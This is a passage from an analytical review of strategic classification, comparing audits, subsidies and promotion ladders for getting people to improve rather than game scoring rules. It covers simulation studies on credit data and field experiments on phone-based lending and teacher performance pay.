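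Estornell and colleagues prove that the best policy is to audit everyone with an accepted report at the same rate. If the designer audited some accepted reports less often than others, liars would submit those, because any accepted report is equally good to them. The designer can follow this policy without knowing how much effort or money it takes people to improve.

Let q be the chance of an audit and u the value of acceptance. Lying is worth u − q(u + C), so someone who could improve at a cost of k prefers to improve if

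k ≤ q(u + C).

The improvement must also be worth the effort, so k can't exceed u. People never combine improving with lying, because a small lie carries the same risk as a large one.

With a fixed number of audits, each liar makes lying safer for the others. Ten audits among 100 accepted people give each person a 10% chance of being audited, but if lying raises the number of accepted people to 200, the chance falls to 5%. Estornell and colleagues therefore choose the policy that is best in the equilibrium with the most lying, and show that it is also best in any other equilibrium.

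A designer who cares only about profit and one who wants as many people as possible to improve choose the same policy, because it is profitable to accept people who improve but not people who lie to get accepted. Making everyone honest is a harder goal. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, prove that checking whether any audit policy can make everyone honest is #P-hard in general, even with two people. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems whose individual solutions are easy to check.

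### An audit of the job test

Gaming the job test isn't free, so the calculation needs one more cost. Suppose the employer audits a share q of the applicants who pass, perhaps by watching them program for an hour. Anyone who turns out to have memorised answers loses F in total. If they lose the pass, worth 2, and pay a fine of 3, F is 5. For an applicant d points short, learning costs 1.5d and memorising now costs 0.4d + qF. Learning is cheaper if

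d < qF/(c⁺ − c⁻).

With q = 0.1, this is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45 points. Applicants less than 0.45 points short of the pass mark learn, those between 0.45 and 3.75 points short memorise, and the rest do nothing.

| Share of passes audited | Expected loss from memorising (qF) | Points short for those who learn | Points short for those who memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Nobody | 0 to 5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.45 to 3.75 |
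| 20% | 1 | 0 to 0.91 | 0.91 to 2.5 |
| 29.3% | 1.47 | 0 to 1.33 | Nobody |

If applicants are spread evenly and the employer audits 10% of passes, only about 12% of those who respond learn, and they learn less than a quarter of a point on average. Total fines are highest when the employer audits about 15% of passes, because more audits catch a larger share of the people who memorise but also lead fewer people to memorise. Estornell and colleagues find a similar pattern in simulations based on four datasets.

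Auditing more than 29.3% of passes doesn't produce any more learning, because nobody more than 1.33 points short would spend over 1.5 per point on a pass worth 2. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, give the general condition. An audit stops someone gaming if

qF ≥ min(cost of improving, value of passing) − cost of gaming.

For someone 3 points short, the right-hand side is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so an expected loss of 0.8 stops them memorising. But they then do nothing, because learning 3 points would cost 4.5. The subsidy of 1.1 per point, by contrast, made learning worthwhile for anyone up to 5 points short.

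These results assume that memorising a little carries the same risk of detection as memorising a lot. If the risk were instead 10% for each memorised point, memorising would cost 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 per point, and nobody would learn. Learning would cost no more than memorising only if the risk were at least 22% per point.

### Choosing what to audit

When people can fake several features, auditing one may lead them to fake another. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider a loan applicant who can get approved honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6. Faking income costs 0.3, faking assets costs 0.2, and getting caught costs 2. If the lender catches each kind of fake 5% of the time, the expected cost is 0.4 for faking income and 0.3 for faking assets, so the applicant fakes assets. If the lender catches each 40% of the time, those costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.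 But if the lender checked only assets, the applicant would fake income at a cost of 0.3.

Each person improves only when audits make all their tricks too expensive. This makes it NP-hard to find the best way to divide a fixed number of inspections among many features when people have different but overlapping sets of tricks. If the lender can instead buy any number of inspections at a constant price, and cares only about stopping gaming, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best plan.

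With enough audits, the designer can keep manipulable features. A lender, for example, can still ask about assets, which may predict repayment well among honest applicants.

### Audit errors and costs

Real audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit detects a share s of the applicants who memorised and wrongly accuses a share α of those who didn't. Both groups now face a risk of losing F, so learning is cheaper than memorising only if

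d < q(s − α)F/(c⁺ − c⁻).

With s = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the limit falls from 0.45 points to 0.32. Applicants who were good enough without preparation also face a 1% chance of losing 5.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that these errors can make extra audits harmful. In a simple version of their model, qualified people pass honestly and unqualified people can only game. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, gaming costs 0.4 in total, passing is worth 2 and F is 5. Audits catch everyone who games but wrongly accuse 10% of honest people. Gaming stops when the employer audits 32% of applicants, and the share of correct decisions jumps from 64% to 98%. Further audits only add false accusations, and the share falls to 95% if the employer audits everyone.

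Only the product qF, the audit rate times the penalty, affects whether people game, so auditing 1% of passes with a penalty of 50 deters as much gaming as auditing 10% with a penalty of 5. The first policy needs fewer audits, and a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that society should prefer smaller penalties and more audits if the harm to an innocent person grows faster than the penalty. In their example, the best penalty for society doesn't depend on how much people gain from gaming, so if gaming becomes more profitable, the designer should audit more often and keep the penalty the same.

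The penalty may have a low limit, because much test preparation breaks no rule and an employer can hardly fine someone for memorising practice questions. If the employer can only withdraw the pass, F is 2, and it must audit 73% of passes to stop all memorising.

Audits can still cost the employer less than a subsidy. When F is 5, the employer must audit 22% of passes to get someone 1 point short to learn. If an audit costs 1, auditing costs 0.22 per person who passes, while the subsidy costs 1.1 per person who learns the point. Audits are therefore cheaper if more than a fifth of those who pass learned a point because of the audits. But applicants who learn are worse off under audits, netting 0.5 compared with 1.6 under the subsidy.

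A designer can also split a budget B between subsidies and audits. In a model by Estornell and colleagues, spending b on subsidies reduces the cost of improvement to a fraction s(b) of its original level, and the rest of the budget pays for audits. If acceptance is worth the same to everyone, the best choice of b maximises (B − b)/s(b). For example, if s(b) = 1/(b + 1), the designer should spend (B − 1)/2 on subsidies, which is nearly half of a large budget.

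All these policies work only if people believe the audits will happen. Once nobody games the test, an audit finds nothing, and the employer may be tempted to stop paying for audits. The audit must also be harder to game than the test. If applicants can memorise answers for the programming session too, those who memorised will look the same as those who learned. Then s equals α, and the audit gives nobody a reason to learn.

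## Simulated populations

The theorems show when a rule, a subsidy or a sequence of tests can make improvement worthwhile, but they rarely predict how many people would improve or how much a designer's mistakes would worsen the results. Researchers estimate both by simulating people. They take each person's starting features from a dataset or invent them, assign a cost to each action, and compute each person's best response to a rule.

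Several of these studies use FICO credit scores, which are standard in the US, from data the Federal Reserve published in 2007. The data give the distribution of scores in four demographic groups and the share of people at each score who repay.

### Favouring improvable features

Chen and colleagues' method chooses a classifier's weights by balancing the errors that gaming causes against people's chance to pass by improving. They tested it on one synthetic dataset and four real ones, on credit-card default, income, German loans and spam. Changing an improvable feature costs 1 per unit, and changing a manipulable one costs √0.2 (about 0.45). They compared their classifier with three others: an ordinary one that ignores how people respond, one that leaves out manipulable features, and one that treats every response as gaming and is trained to withstand it.

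The first figure in each cell below is the error rate if people change only manipulable features. The second is the improvement rate, the share of unqualified people who would pass if they could change only improvable features.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Manipulable features dropped | All responses treated as gaming | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 35% / 44% | 30% / 41% | 37% / 35% | 29% / 56% |
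| Income | 49% / 26% | 34% / 62% | 29% / 32% | 29% / 52% |
| German loans | 39% / 32% | 36% / 34% | 37% / 29% | 34% / 53% |
| Spam | 39% / 28% | 10% / 17% | 16% / 18% | 15% / 40% |

The new method does well on both measures, but it isn't always the best. Dropping the manipulable features gives fewer errors on spam and a higher improvement rate on income, although that rate varied widely between runs. The new method also makes more errors than the ordinary classifier on three of the datasets if nobody responds. On spam, for example, its error rate is 14%, compared with 7% for the ordinary classifier.

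The improvement rate can overstate improvement because its formula counts every unqualified person who ends up accepted, including those the classifier would have accepted even if they had changed nothing. A rule that accepted everybody would score 100%. Chen and colleagues write that their classifiers lead to less manipulation, but they report no manipulation rate. Their error rates are for a worst case in which everyone who responds to the classifier does so by gaming it.

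They used the synthetic data, where they knew the true causes, to test what happens when a designer misjudges whether a feature is improvable or manipulable. With every feature labelled correctly, their method had an error rate of 21% and an improvement rate of 23%, both the best of the four. When they labelled a manipulable feature as improvable, their method's error rate rose to 25%, while the classifier that dropped the features still labelled manipulable had an error rate of 11%. When they labelled an improvable feature as manipulable, their method's error rate was 24%, twice that of the ordinary classifier.

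The ordinary classifier's improvement rate was 12% with correct labels, 37% with the first mistake and 1% with the second. That classifier doesn't use the labels, so the measure of improvement probably does. If so, it counts gaming as improvement whenever the designer mistakes gaming for improvement, and the steady rate of the paper's own method, between 20% and 23% in all three cases, is less reassuring than it looks.

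Some responses also went in the wrong direction. On the credit-card data, the best response for one rejected person included lowering their education level. When Chen and colleagues added a penalty for weights that reward such changes, the same person's best response became clearing a month of overdue payments.

### When new features bring new outcomes

Shrivastava and colleagues compared four ways of training a classifier on four real datasets and a synthetic one. As in their model, everyone who changes their features becomes as likely to qualify as people who already had the new features. The table gives the error rate after people respond. The last column shows results for the method of Attias and colleagues, which assumes that people can improve by a fixed distance whatever the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues note that this assumption makes the comparison imperfect.

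| Dataset | Ignores responses | Treats responses as gaming | Anticipates improvement | Assumes a fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 62.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 17.9% |
| Home-equity credit | 38.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% | 25.7% |
| Law school | 5.3% | 30.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| ACS (newer census income) | 40.6% | 19.5% | 6.4% | 36.1% |
| Synthetic | 36.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% | 8.1% |

Treating responses as gaming was safer than ignoring them on four of the datasets, as the theorem about the best rules of each kind would suggest. The law-school data are a large exception. The theorem concerns the best possible rules, but these rules came from limited data, and both rules for the law-school data had extra weight on the rarer outcome to correct for an imbalance.

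The newer census data show that a cautious rule can prevent many people from improving. When the classifier was designed to treat responses as gaming, 794 people responded and 725 of them went from unqualified to qualified. When the design allowed for improvement, 2,640 responded and 2,310 became qualified. When the design ignored responses, 4,091 responded but only 1,330 became qualified.

These people became qualified through a simulated draw that treats every change as real, so the results provide little evidence about the job test.

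In their experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one, Attias and colleagues also assume that all change is real improvement. They trained some classifiers to be especially careful about accepting unqualified people. These often made more errors at first, because they rejected more qualified people, but their errors fell quickly, in some cases to zero, as the researchers let people improve more. This fits the theory that a cautious pass mark does little harm if qualified people can improve enough to reach it.

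### Subsidies for borrowers

Jin and colleagues simulated their subsidy on FICO scores, scaled from 0 to 1. Raising a score from 0 to 1 costs 8 by improving and 4 by gaming, and a loan and a correct decision are each worth 1. Gaming is therefore worthwhile only for increases of up to 0.25, so everybody gets a loan if the pass mark is below 0.25.

The smallest discount that makes people improve is 8 − 4 = 4 per unit, or 0.04 for each hundredth of the scale. A lender who cares only about correct decisions gains from subsidising an improvement of one hundredth only if that improvement raises the chance of repayment by more than 4 percentage points. Since the chance of repayment rises steeply only in the middle of the scale, the subsidy's value depends heavily on where the lender sets the mark.

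As the mark varied, the lender's net gain from the subsidy correlated at 0.92 with the increase in borrowers' chance of repayment. The lender could always offer no subsidy, so having the option could never leave it worse off. In other runs, the lender gained less from the subsidy when the difference between the costs of gaming and improving was larger, which is discouraging for an employer whose applicants can memorise the material at a cost of 0.4 but learn it only at a cost of 1.5.

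In the simulations, Hispanic borrowers improved slightly more than Caucasian borrowers when pass marks were low, because more of them had scores just below the mark. Caucasian borrowers improved much more when pass marks were high. To study unequal costs, Jin and colleagues treated a fifth of the Caucasian group as a hypothetical disadvantaged subgroup, with a cost of 10 for improving and 5 for gaming. The lender's own subsidy widened the gap in improvement between this subgroup and the rest, as their theorem predicts.

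When a third party ran the subsidy to reduce inequality, it nearly or completely closed the gaps. It also produced more overall improvement than the lender's subsidy. The theory had not settled which subsidy would produce more improvement, because that depends on the costs and the population.

### Pass marks for borrowers

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh used the same credit data to study a lender with no subsidy, whose borrowers each choose once between improving and gaming. Borrowers might improve by paying on time or taking a loan designed to build credit, or game the classifier by paying to be added to a stranger's credit account. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh based the effects of these actions on published figures, so their costs and effects are the best grounded in this group of studies.

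In the simulation, gaming costs 0.2 and adds 0.26 to the score on average. Improving costs 0.3 and adds 0.65 for an unqualified borrower. Improving therefore costs more in total but less per unit of expected gain, at 0.46 compared with 0.77 for gaming. In the job test, learning costs more than gaming both in total and per point.

The gains also seem far too large. The published figures are 45 to 85 points for improvement and 7 to 45 for gaming. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, so a gain of 45 to 85 points is about 8% to 15% of the range. The simulated gains from improvement are 45% to 85% of the range, as if the whole scale were 100 points long. With a pass mark of 0.5, anyone who starts above 0.05 would be certain to pass by improving.

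In 50 simulation runs with 1,000 borrowers from each group, a lender that anticipated how borrowers would respond got more unqualified borrowers to improve than one that didn't, and it brought the share of qualified borrowers close to 100%. Unqualified borrowers also gamed less, except when fewer than about a quarter of the group were qualified at the start.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh had proved that, under several conditions, a lender that anticipates responses sets a higher mark than one that does not. They relaxed some of those conditions in the simulation, and the lender that anticipated responses set a lower mark when most of a group started out unqualified.

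The lender also had to accept equal shares of African American and Caucasian borrowers. A lender that ignored responses met this requirement by greatly lowering the cutoff for African American borrowers, which left fewer of them with a reason to improve. The acceptance rates also became unequal once people responded. A lender that anticipated responses lowered the cutoff only modestly because it expected improvement to close part of the gap.

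### Promotion ladders with four sets of costs

For their February 2026 paper on promotion, Huang and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the best ladder of two to eight levels, where the designer chooses the marks and the reward for each level. The simulated people have starting skills based on FICO scores, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their discount and retention factors are both 0.8, so the effective cost of improvement is 36% of the actual cost.

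| Cost of improving | Cost of gaming | Effective price of improving | Levels | Reward per level | Top mark | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 6 | 1.80 | 10.76 | 630.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 7 | 2.51 | 11.92 | 629.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 2 | 4.48 | 11.98 | 628.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 8 | 0.63 | 7.98 | 107.9 |

In the first three cases, someone who starts with no skill improves steadily to the top. The fourth case uses the job test's costs, which make gaming cheaper than the effective price of improvement, so no ladder can work. The optimiser's best attempt gets people to game. The simulated person reaches the fifth of eight levels and stays there without ever improving.

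The other three utilities are almost equal, even though the cost of improving is nearly twice as high in the second case as in the first. This is because of how Huang and colleagues define the designer's utility. In each round, a point of skill raises it by 5, while a reward of 1.80 per level for someone at the sixth level lowers it by only 0.11. The designer can therefore offset higher improvement costs with larger rewards, with almost no loss of utility. An employer who had to pay the rewards in full would see much larger differences.

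Most of the designer's utility of 107.9 in the fourth case probably comes from skill that people had before they faced the ladder. Someone who starts with a skill of 5 and never improves contributes about 83 as that skill fades. The ladder therefore probably achieved less than a sixth of what the others did, even though the utility is about a sixth of theirs.

### When the designer misjudges people

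In practice, a designer has to estimate how patient and forgetful people are. Huang and colleagues took the first case in the table, gave the designer one wrong estimate at a time, and let the simulated people respond according to their true characteristics. The table shows how much utility the designer lost. Brackets show the share of gaming at the end of the run where it wasn't zero.

| Quantity misjudged | 30% too low | 10% too low | 10% too high | 30% too high |
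|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 0.2% | 0.4% | 82.4% (100%) | 81.3% (100%) |
| Patience | 0.1% | 0.0% | 32.8% (28%) | 50.9% (100%) |
| Cost of improving | 15.2% (99%) | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cost of gaming | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| Boost from promotion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Overestimating retention by 10% reduces the designer's utility to about 111, close to its value when no ladder can work. The drop is large because a small error in retention can mean a much larger error in forgetting. If the true retention factor is 0.8, people forget 20% of their skill between tests. A designer who believes it is 0.88 expects them to forget only 12%, and sets marks that take far more relearning than people are willing to do.

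A designer who thinks people forget more, care less about the future or find improvement harder than they do loses at most 0.4%, so Huang and colleagues recommend erring in this cautious direction.

Misjudging the boost makes no difference in this experiment, but the true boost is only 0.01 per level, so even a 30% error is tiny. Overestimating retention or patience by 30% would put the factor at 1.04, above its maximum of 1, so the optimiser presumably used a capped value. The experiment also changes only one estimate at a time, whereas an optimistic employer might well overestimate both patience and retention.

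In runs with other parameter values, retention raised people's long-run skill more than patience did. A boost of 0.5 per level reduced the share of honest effort, because promotion alone then gave people most of the skill they needed to stay at their level.

### Tests that involve chance

In the simulations for their May 2026 paper, where decisions depend partly on chance, Huang and colleagues set the cost of improving at 0.80 and the cost of gaming at 0.75. They compared a person who never games with one who never improves, across 10,000 tests. They kept the top mark at 3 and varied the number of levels below it. Adding levels, which made the steps smaller, put the person who never games further ahead in both average level and average utility.

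The two costs are so close that it is easy to make honest effort the better choice. By the formula for the effective price, the impossibility result applies only if the product of the discount and retention factors is below 1 − 0.75/0.80, or about 0.06. With the job test's costs, that threshold is 0.73. These simulations don't test the larger differences in cost at which the paper's guarantee fails.

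In another simulation, people improved on some tests and gamed others, choosing at random each time. On a ladder of ten levels, people who improved on more than about 40% of tests spent most of their time at the top. But the designer's decisions were less accurate when people improved on up to a tenth of tests than when they never improved, because the occasional gain in skill let them reach more levels by gaming.

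With higher rewards, the honest and the dishonest person both reached higher levels, but the difference in utility between them narrowed. More confident classifiers helped both, and helped the honest person more consistently.

### Assumed costs and perfect responses

The credit data in these simulations contain no record of people learning a rule and changing their scores, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond. A simulation that starts from real FICO scores has a realistic number of people near a pass mark, but the scores don't show what those people would do to reach it.

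The costs matter most, but nobody measured them for the people in the data. Improving costs 1.07 times as much as gaming in the May simulations, 1.5 times in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's, 2 times in Jin and colleagues' and about 2.2 times in Chen and colleagues'. The job test's ratio of 3.75 appears only in the promotion case that failed. Even the published figures behind Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's simulation are averages, which don't show how costs vary between borrowers.

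The researchers programmed the simulated people to choose their best response to the classifier. These people know the rule, calculate correctly and never refuse to cheat on principle. When they improve exactly as a theorem predicts, this confirms that the code matches the algebra. The simulations are more useful for measuring sensitivity to errors, such as the damage from overestimating retention, but those results still describe people who behave as the model assumes. A real programmer might misunderstand the pay grades, enjoy learning or copy a colleague.

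## Experiments with people facing a scoring rule

Real people have to work out a scoring rule for themselves, and researchers can measure how far they fall short of the best response and what they give up to make each response. Two large trials of teacher pay also tested whether higher scores came with more learning.

### How close people come to the best response

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, gave 100 people in the US a planning problem. Each participant advised a family member who was applying to college and had 10 hours to prepare. An AI system would score the application, and a bar chart accurately showed how much each part counted. Some participants saw only a résumé and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The parts' weights were either similar or very unequal.

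The first four hours on any part added 5 points each to that part's score, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. With two unequal parts, the best plan was 8 hours on the résumé and 2 on the cover letter. This holds whenever the résumé has between two and five times the weight of the cover letter, because the fifth hour on the résumé then adds more to the total than the first hour on the cover letter, but the ninth adds less.

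| Parts and weights | Participants | Found a best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal | 24 | 1 |

The tasks with similar weights were much easier. When the task had two parts, any plan that put no more than 6 hours into either one was optimal, so participants could succeed by splitting their time evenly. Those who didn't choose an optimal plan put too many hours into the résumé, which started with the lower score.

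When the weights were unequal, participants still spread their time too evenly. With two parts, they spent on average 2.1 hours too little on the résumé. With four, they spent about 4 hours on the interview instead of the optimal 8. Any time spent on the LinkedIn profile was wasted, but 18 of the 24 participants spent some on it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues explain much of this with a formula that economists use to describe how people misjudge probabilities. A person treats the largest weight θ as if it were

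exp(−(−ln θ)^γ),

where γ = 1 means no misjudgement and lower values mean more. They estimate that γ was at most 0.64 for participants who followed this pattern with two unequal parts. At that value, a résumé weight of 0.78 seems like 0.66. The cover letter then seems to count about half as much as the résumé, when it really counts for little more than a quarter as much, and the person spends 6 hours on the résumé and 4 on the cover letter.

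With weights of 0.78 and 0.22, this mistake loses only 7% of the possible gain. The best plan adds 25.6 points to the total score, and the 6-and-4 plan, which misplaces a fifth of the person's time, adds 23.9. Participants also had little reason to look for the exact optimum, since they earned $16 an hour and the paper mentions no bonus for a good plan.

The habit of spreading effort could matter more to a designer. People who give some time to everything on a list would pad their résumés a little even when a low weight on keywords makes it a waste of effort. The same habit might lead some applicants for the job test to learn a little even though memorising takes less effort. The experiment does not show whether this happens, because its task does not distinguish an hour spent gaining experience from an hour spent improving a résumé's wording.

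Ebrahimi and colleagues show in a theoretical model that an employer can either gain or lose when applicants are bad at gaming. Applicants who misjudge the scoring rule's weights may stop short of the pass mark or not try at all. If most of them are unqualified, the employer makes fewer mistakes, but if most are qualified, it loses good applicants. The employer can end up worse off even if it knows that applicants misjudge the weights and adjusts the rule.

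### Measuring the cost of gaming

Many phone-based lenders in Kenya set credit limits based on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise the limit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitates these lenders. Financial regulations ruled out loans, so the app paid people according to what it inferred about their income, intelligence or overall phone activity. The researchers recruited 1,557 adults around Nairobi, who could keep the app for about 16 weeks. The experiment had three parts.

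1. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change anything. This showed the researchers how each person normally used their phone and how phone use related to answers in a survey.
2. In other weeks, the app offered a payment for a single behaviour, chosen at random. One offer was 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent.
3. In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as, for example, high earners. Chance decided whether a participant faced a standard rule or one that allowed for gaming, and whether they could see the weights.

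The second part estimated the cost of changing each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by a units costs αa²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If every unit earns a payment of b, a person stops when the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which is when αa = b. The researchers chose b and observed a, so they calculated α as b/a.

For outgoing texts, α was 0.035 (in cents per text squared), so a payment of 1 cent per text leads to about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, α was 0.591, so a payment of 1 cent per call leads to fewer than two extra calls a week. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. When people enrolled, the researchers discussed with them how to change each kind of behaviour, because borrowers would eventually find such tricks.

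A standard rule uses the weights that best predict income from normal behaviour. The new rule uses the weights that best predict it after people respond. For a person of average gaming ability, a weight of wₖ on behaviour k shifts that behaviour by wₖ/αₖ, so the designer looks for weights that minimise the average of

(y − w₀ − Σ wₖ(xₖ + wₖ/αₖ))²,

where y is the payment the person ought to get, w₀ is a constant and xₖ is their normal behaviour. A behaviour that is easy to change therefore gets less weight, even if it predicts income well. In the income rule, the penalty for each outgoing text fell from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, while the reward for each outgoing call hardly changed.

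The table shows the typical error in the payments, in dollars, across all three characteristics.

| Situation | Standard rule | Rule that allows for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, weights hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, weights shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When participants could see the weights, the new rule's error was 13% lower than the standard rule's. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, whereas replacing a hidden standard rule with a published new rule raised the error by 8%. A lender that has to disclose its rule might therefore lose less accuracy than it fears if it also switches to the new rule.

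These figures have several limitations. The comparison with visible weights uses 252 weeks of individual behaviour under one rule and 216 under the other. About a third of the new rule's advantage appeared even when the weights were hidden, possibly because smaller weights make a rule less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. The typical error was larger than the average payment, which was only about $3. Phone use explained about 2% of the variation in income, so it gives any rule little information about income.

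The size of the response is also puzzling. Participants who saw the income rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts a week, as the rule encouraged, but both differences could be due to chance. The published weights and costs imply that an average person could gain only about 5 cents a week by gaming the standard income rule. That is too little to explain the 63-cent rise in the rule's error, unless a few people responded far more strongly than the rest.

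The experiment tests resistance to gaming, not improvement. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, and Björkegren and colleagues explicitly leave out behaviours that cause the outcome, such as studying for an exam. They measured c− for many features but had no c+ to compare it with. An employer could use the same method to measure what it costs applicants to gain a point by memorising answers. To measure the cost of gaining a point by learning, it would have to pay people for learning, which would require a test on which memorising answers doesn't raise scores.

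Employers who can't run such an experiment might ask experts instead. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from PhDs to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The costs implied by their predictions correlated with the measured costs at 0.75 but were too low. Underestimating may be the safer error, since in Huang and colleagues' simulated promotion ladder, a designer who underestimated the cost of gaming by 30% lost almost nothing.

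### Teachers paid by their pupils' scores

Paying teachers by exam results gives them a choice much like the one in the job test. They can teach better, which raises pupils' knowledge and scores, or they can drill pupils for the exam. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving pupils other tests that don't affect anyone's pay.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial in 100 rural Kenyan primary schools. Teachers at 50 of the schools, chosen at random, could earn rewards for their pupils' exam scores, and the other 50 schools were controls. Pupils in the reward schools scored higher on the exams tied to the rewards, but not on unrelated exams. Their teachers held more test preparation sessions but did not come to work more often or set more homework. According to a 2003 version of the paper, they also did not change how they taught.

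Part of the gain came from how the reward formula scored absent pupils. To discourage teachers from letting weak pupils drop out, the formula gave a low score to anyone who missed the exam. The dropout rate stayed the same, but more of the enrolled pupils took the exam. If 30 pupils in a class of 40 take the exam and average 50 points, and the 10 who miss it count as 15 points each, the class average is 41.3. If five of the absent pupils then take the exam and score 40 each, the average rises to 44.4, although nobody has learned anything. Taking the exam may still be good for those five pupils, but the higher average would not show that teaching had improved.

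The gains on the rewarded exams disappeared after the programme ended. On its own, this is weak evidence that teachers had raised scores only for the short run, since pupils also forget what they have really learned. The unrelated exams are better evidence because pupils took them while the rewards were in place, but pupils might still have learned something real that only the rewarded exams covered.

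In the Indian trial, by contrast, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found that pupils whose teachers could earn a bonus did better on the tests that determined it, on both "mechanical" and "conceptual" questions. They also did better in subjects that carried no bonus. According to the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2009), the sample was 500 schools with about 55,000 pupils. Some schools paid bonuses to individual teachers, and others paid them to the teachers as a group. Two further groups of schools got either a grant or an additional teacher instead, and the rest were controls.

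An early account of the trial, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries: Experimental Evidence from India*, reports gains of 0.19 standard deviations in maths and 0.12 in language. The maths gain would move a median pupil to about the 58th percentile. The average bonus was only 3% of a teacher's annual pay. According to a summary by PDEL, a policy research lab at the University of California San Diego, the researchers found no evidence that teachers gamed the programme, and pupils were no more likely to leave the bonus schools than the control schools. The extra resources also raised scores, but the bonuses were three times as cost-effective.

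| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the reward | Exam scores, with a low score for absent pupils | Average improvement in test scores |
| Tests tied to pay | Higher scores | Higher scores, including on conceptual questions |
| Other tests | No gain on unrelated exams | Gains in subjects without a bonus |

The content of the tests may explain some of the difference. If a test includes questions that require understanding, drilling raises only part of the score, while better teaching raises all of it. A teacher would need a separate trick for the conceptual questions to match the effect of better teaching, just as the students graded on homework and a test needed two tricks. In the theory's terms, the Indian tests may have raised κ for good teaching, perhaps to 1.

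Outside examiners gave the Indian tests, which makes it harder for teachers to help pupils cheat. This probably explains less, because the main response in Kenya was extra preparation, which outside examiners don't prevent.

The Indian bonus depended on average improvement in test scores, so a teacher could gain from the progress of weak pupils as well as strong ones. But drilling can also raise scores, so paying for improvement on a test doesn't by itself favour teaching over drilling. Individual and group bonuses worked equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses worked better in the second.

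The effort required of teachers may also have differed between the two countries. If the Indian teachers had simple ways to teach better that they weren't using, c+ was low for them, and even a small bonus could have been enough. Neither trial measured this effort. Random assignment makes the comparison between schools within each country reliable, but the trials differ in their tests, rewards and schools, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered.

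### Changing the price of gaming

None of these four studies varied the cost of gaming relative to the cost of improving, although the theory's predictions depend on it. The teacher trials compared a reward with no reward. Björkegren and colleagues raised the payment for one behaviour at a time, but every behaviour was a form of gaming. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed the number of features and their weights but used the same schedule of points per hour for every feature and participant.

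*Rent-seeking versus productive activities in a multi-task experiment* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Sonnemans, 2011) is an older laboratory experiment that comes closer. Participants could either produce something of value or engage in rent-seeking, trying to get a larger share without producing more. Incentives such as performance pay can encourage both. Standard theory predicts that such incentives become less useful as rent-seeking becomes more effective, just as a scoring rule becomes less useful when each unit of gaming effort earns more points.

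The results mostly agreed with this prediction, but people's willingness to return good treatment reduced the harm considerably. The best-response models leave this motive out, so an employer who treats applicants well might get more learning than the models predict. People have less reason to reciprocate under a published rule, though, since it may apply to thousands of strangers who never meet its designer. The experiment also concerned ownership and pay rather than a classifier, so its results don't show how much easier gaming must be than learning before people stop learning for a test.

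There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that lets people choose between improving and gaming a published rule. The nearest ones leave out one of the two options or don't separate them:

- *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) compares how people write image captions for a human judge and for ChatGPT. The researchers chose several judging criteria partly to stop participants gaming the task.
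- In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), participants draw a number and can lie about it to a human or machine auditor. They have no honest way to improve the number.
- Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, had 1,491 volunteers write fundraising messages. Those with little commitment to the cause put in 11–14% less effort when an AI evaluated them, but this is a measure of how much effort they made and not of what kind.

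Naggita's thesis uses theory and datasets to study agents who can both improve and game. Its one human experiment is on a different topic, how parents react when children are aggressive towards robots and other home devices. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compares the standard models with responses from language models rather than from human participants.

Researchers could test this directly by paying people to pass a programming quiz, selling them leaked answers at randomly chosen prices, and later giving everyone a second quiz with new questions to measure what they had learned. If each further point takes the same effort or money as the last and people choose their best response, each person should switch from memorising to learning once the answers are priced above what they would pay to avoid studying. If each further point takes more than the last, people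 should mix the two and shift gradually towards learning as the price rises. People who spread their effort as participants did in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment would also shift gradually, so the researchers would need to measure how much effort or money each further point takes to tell the two explanations apart.

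## Observed responses to scoring rules in public use

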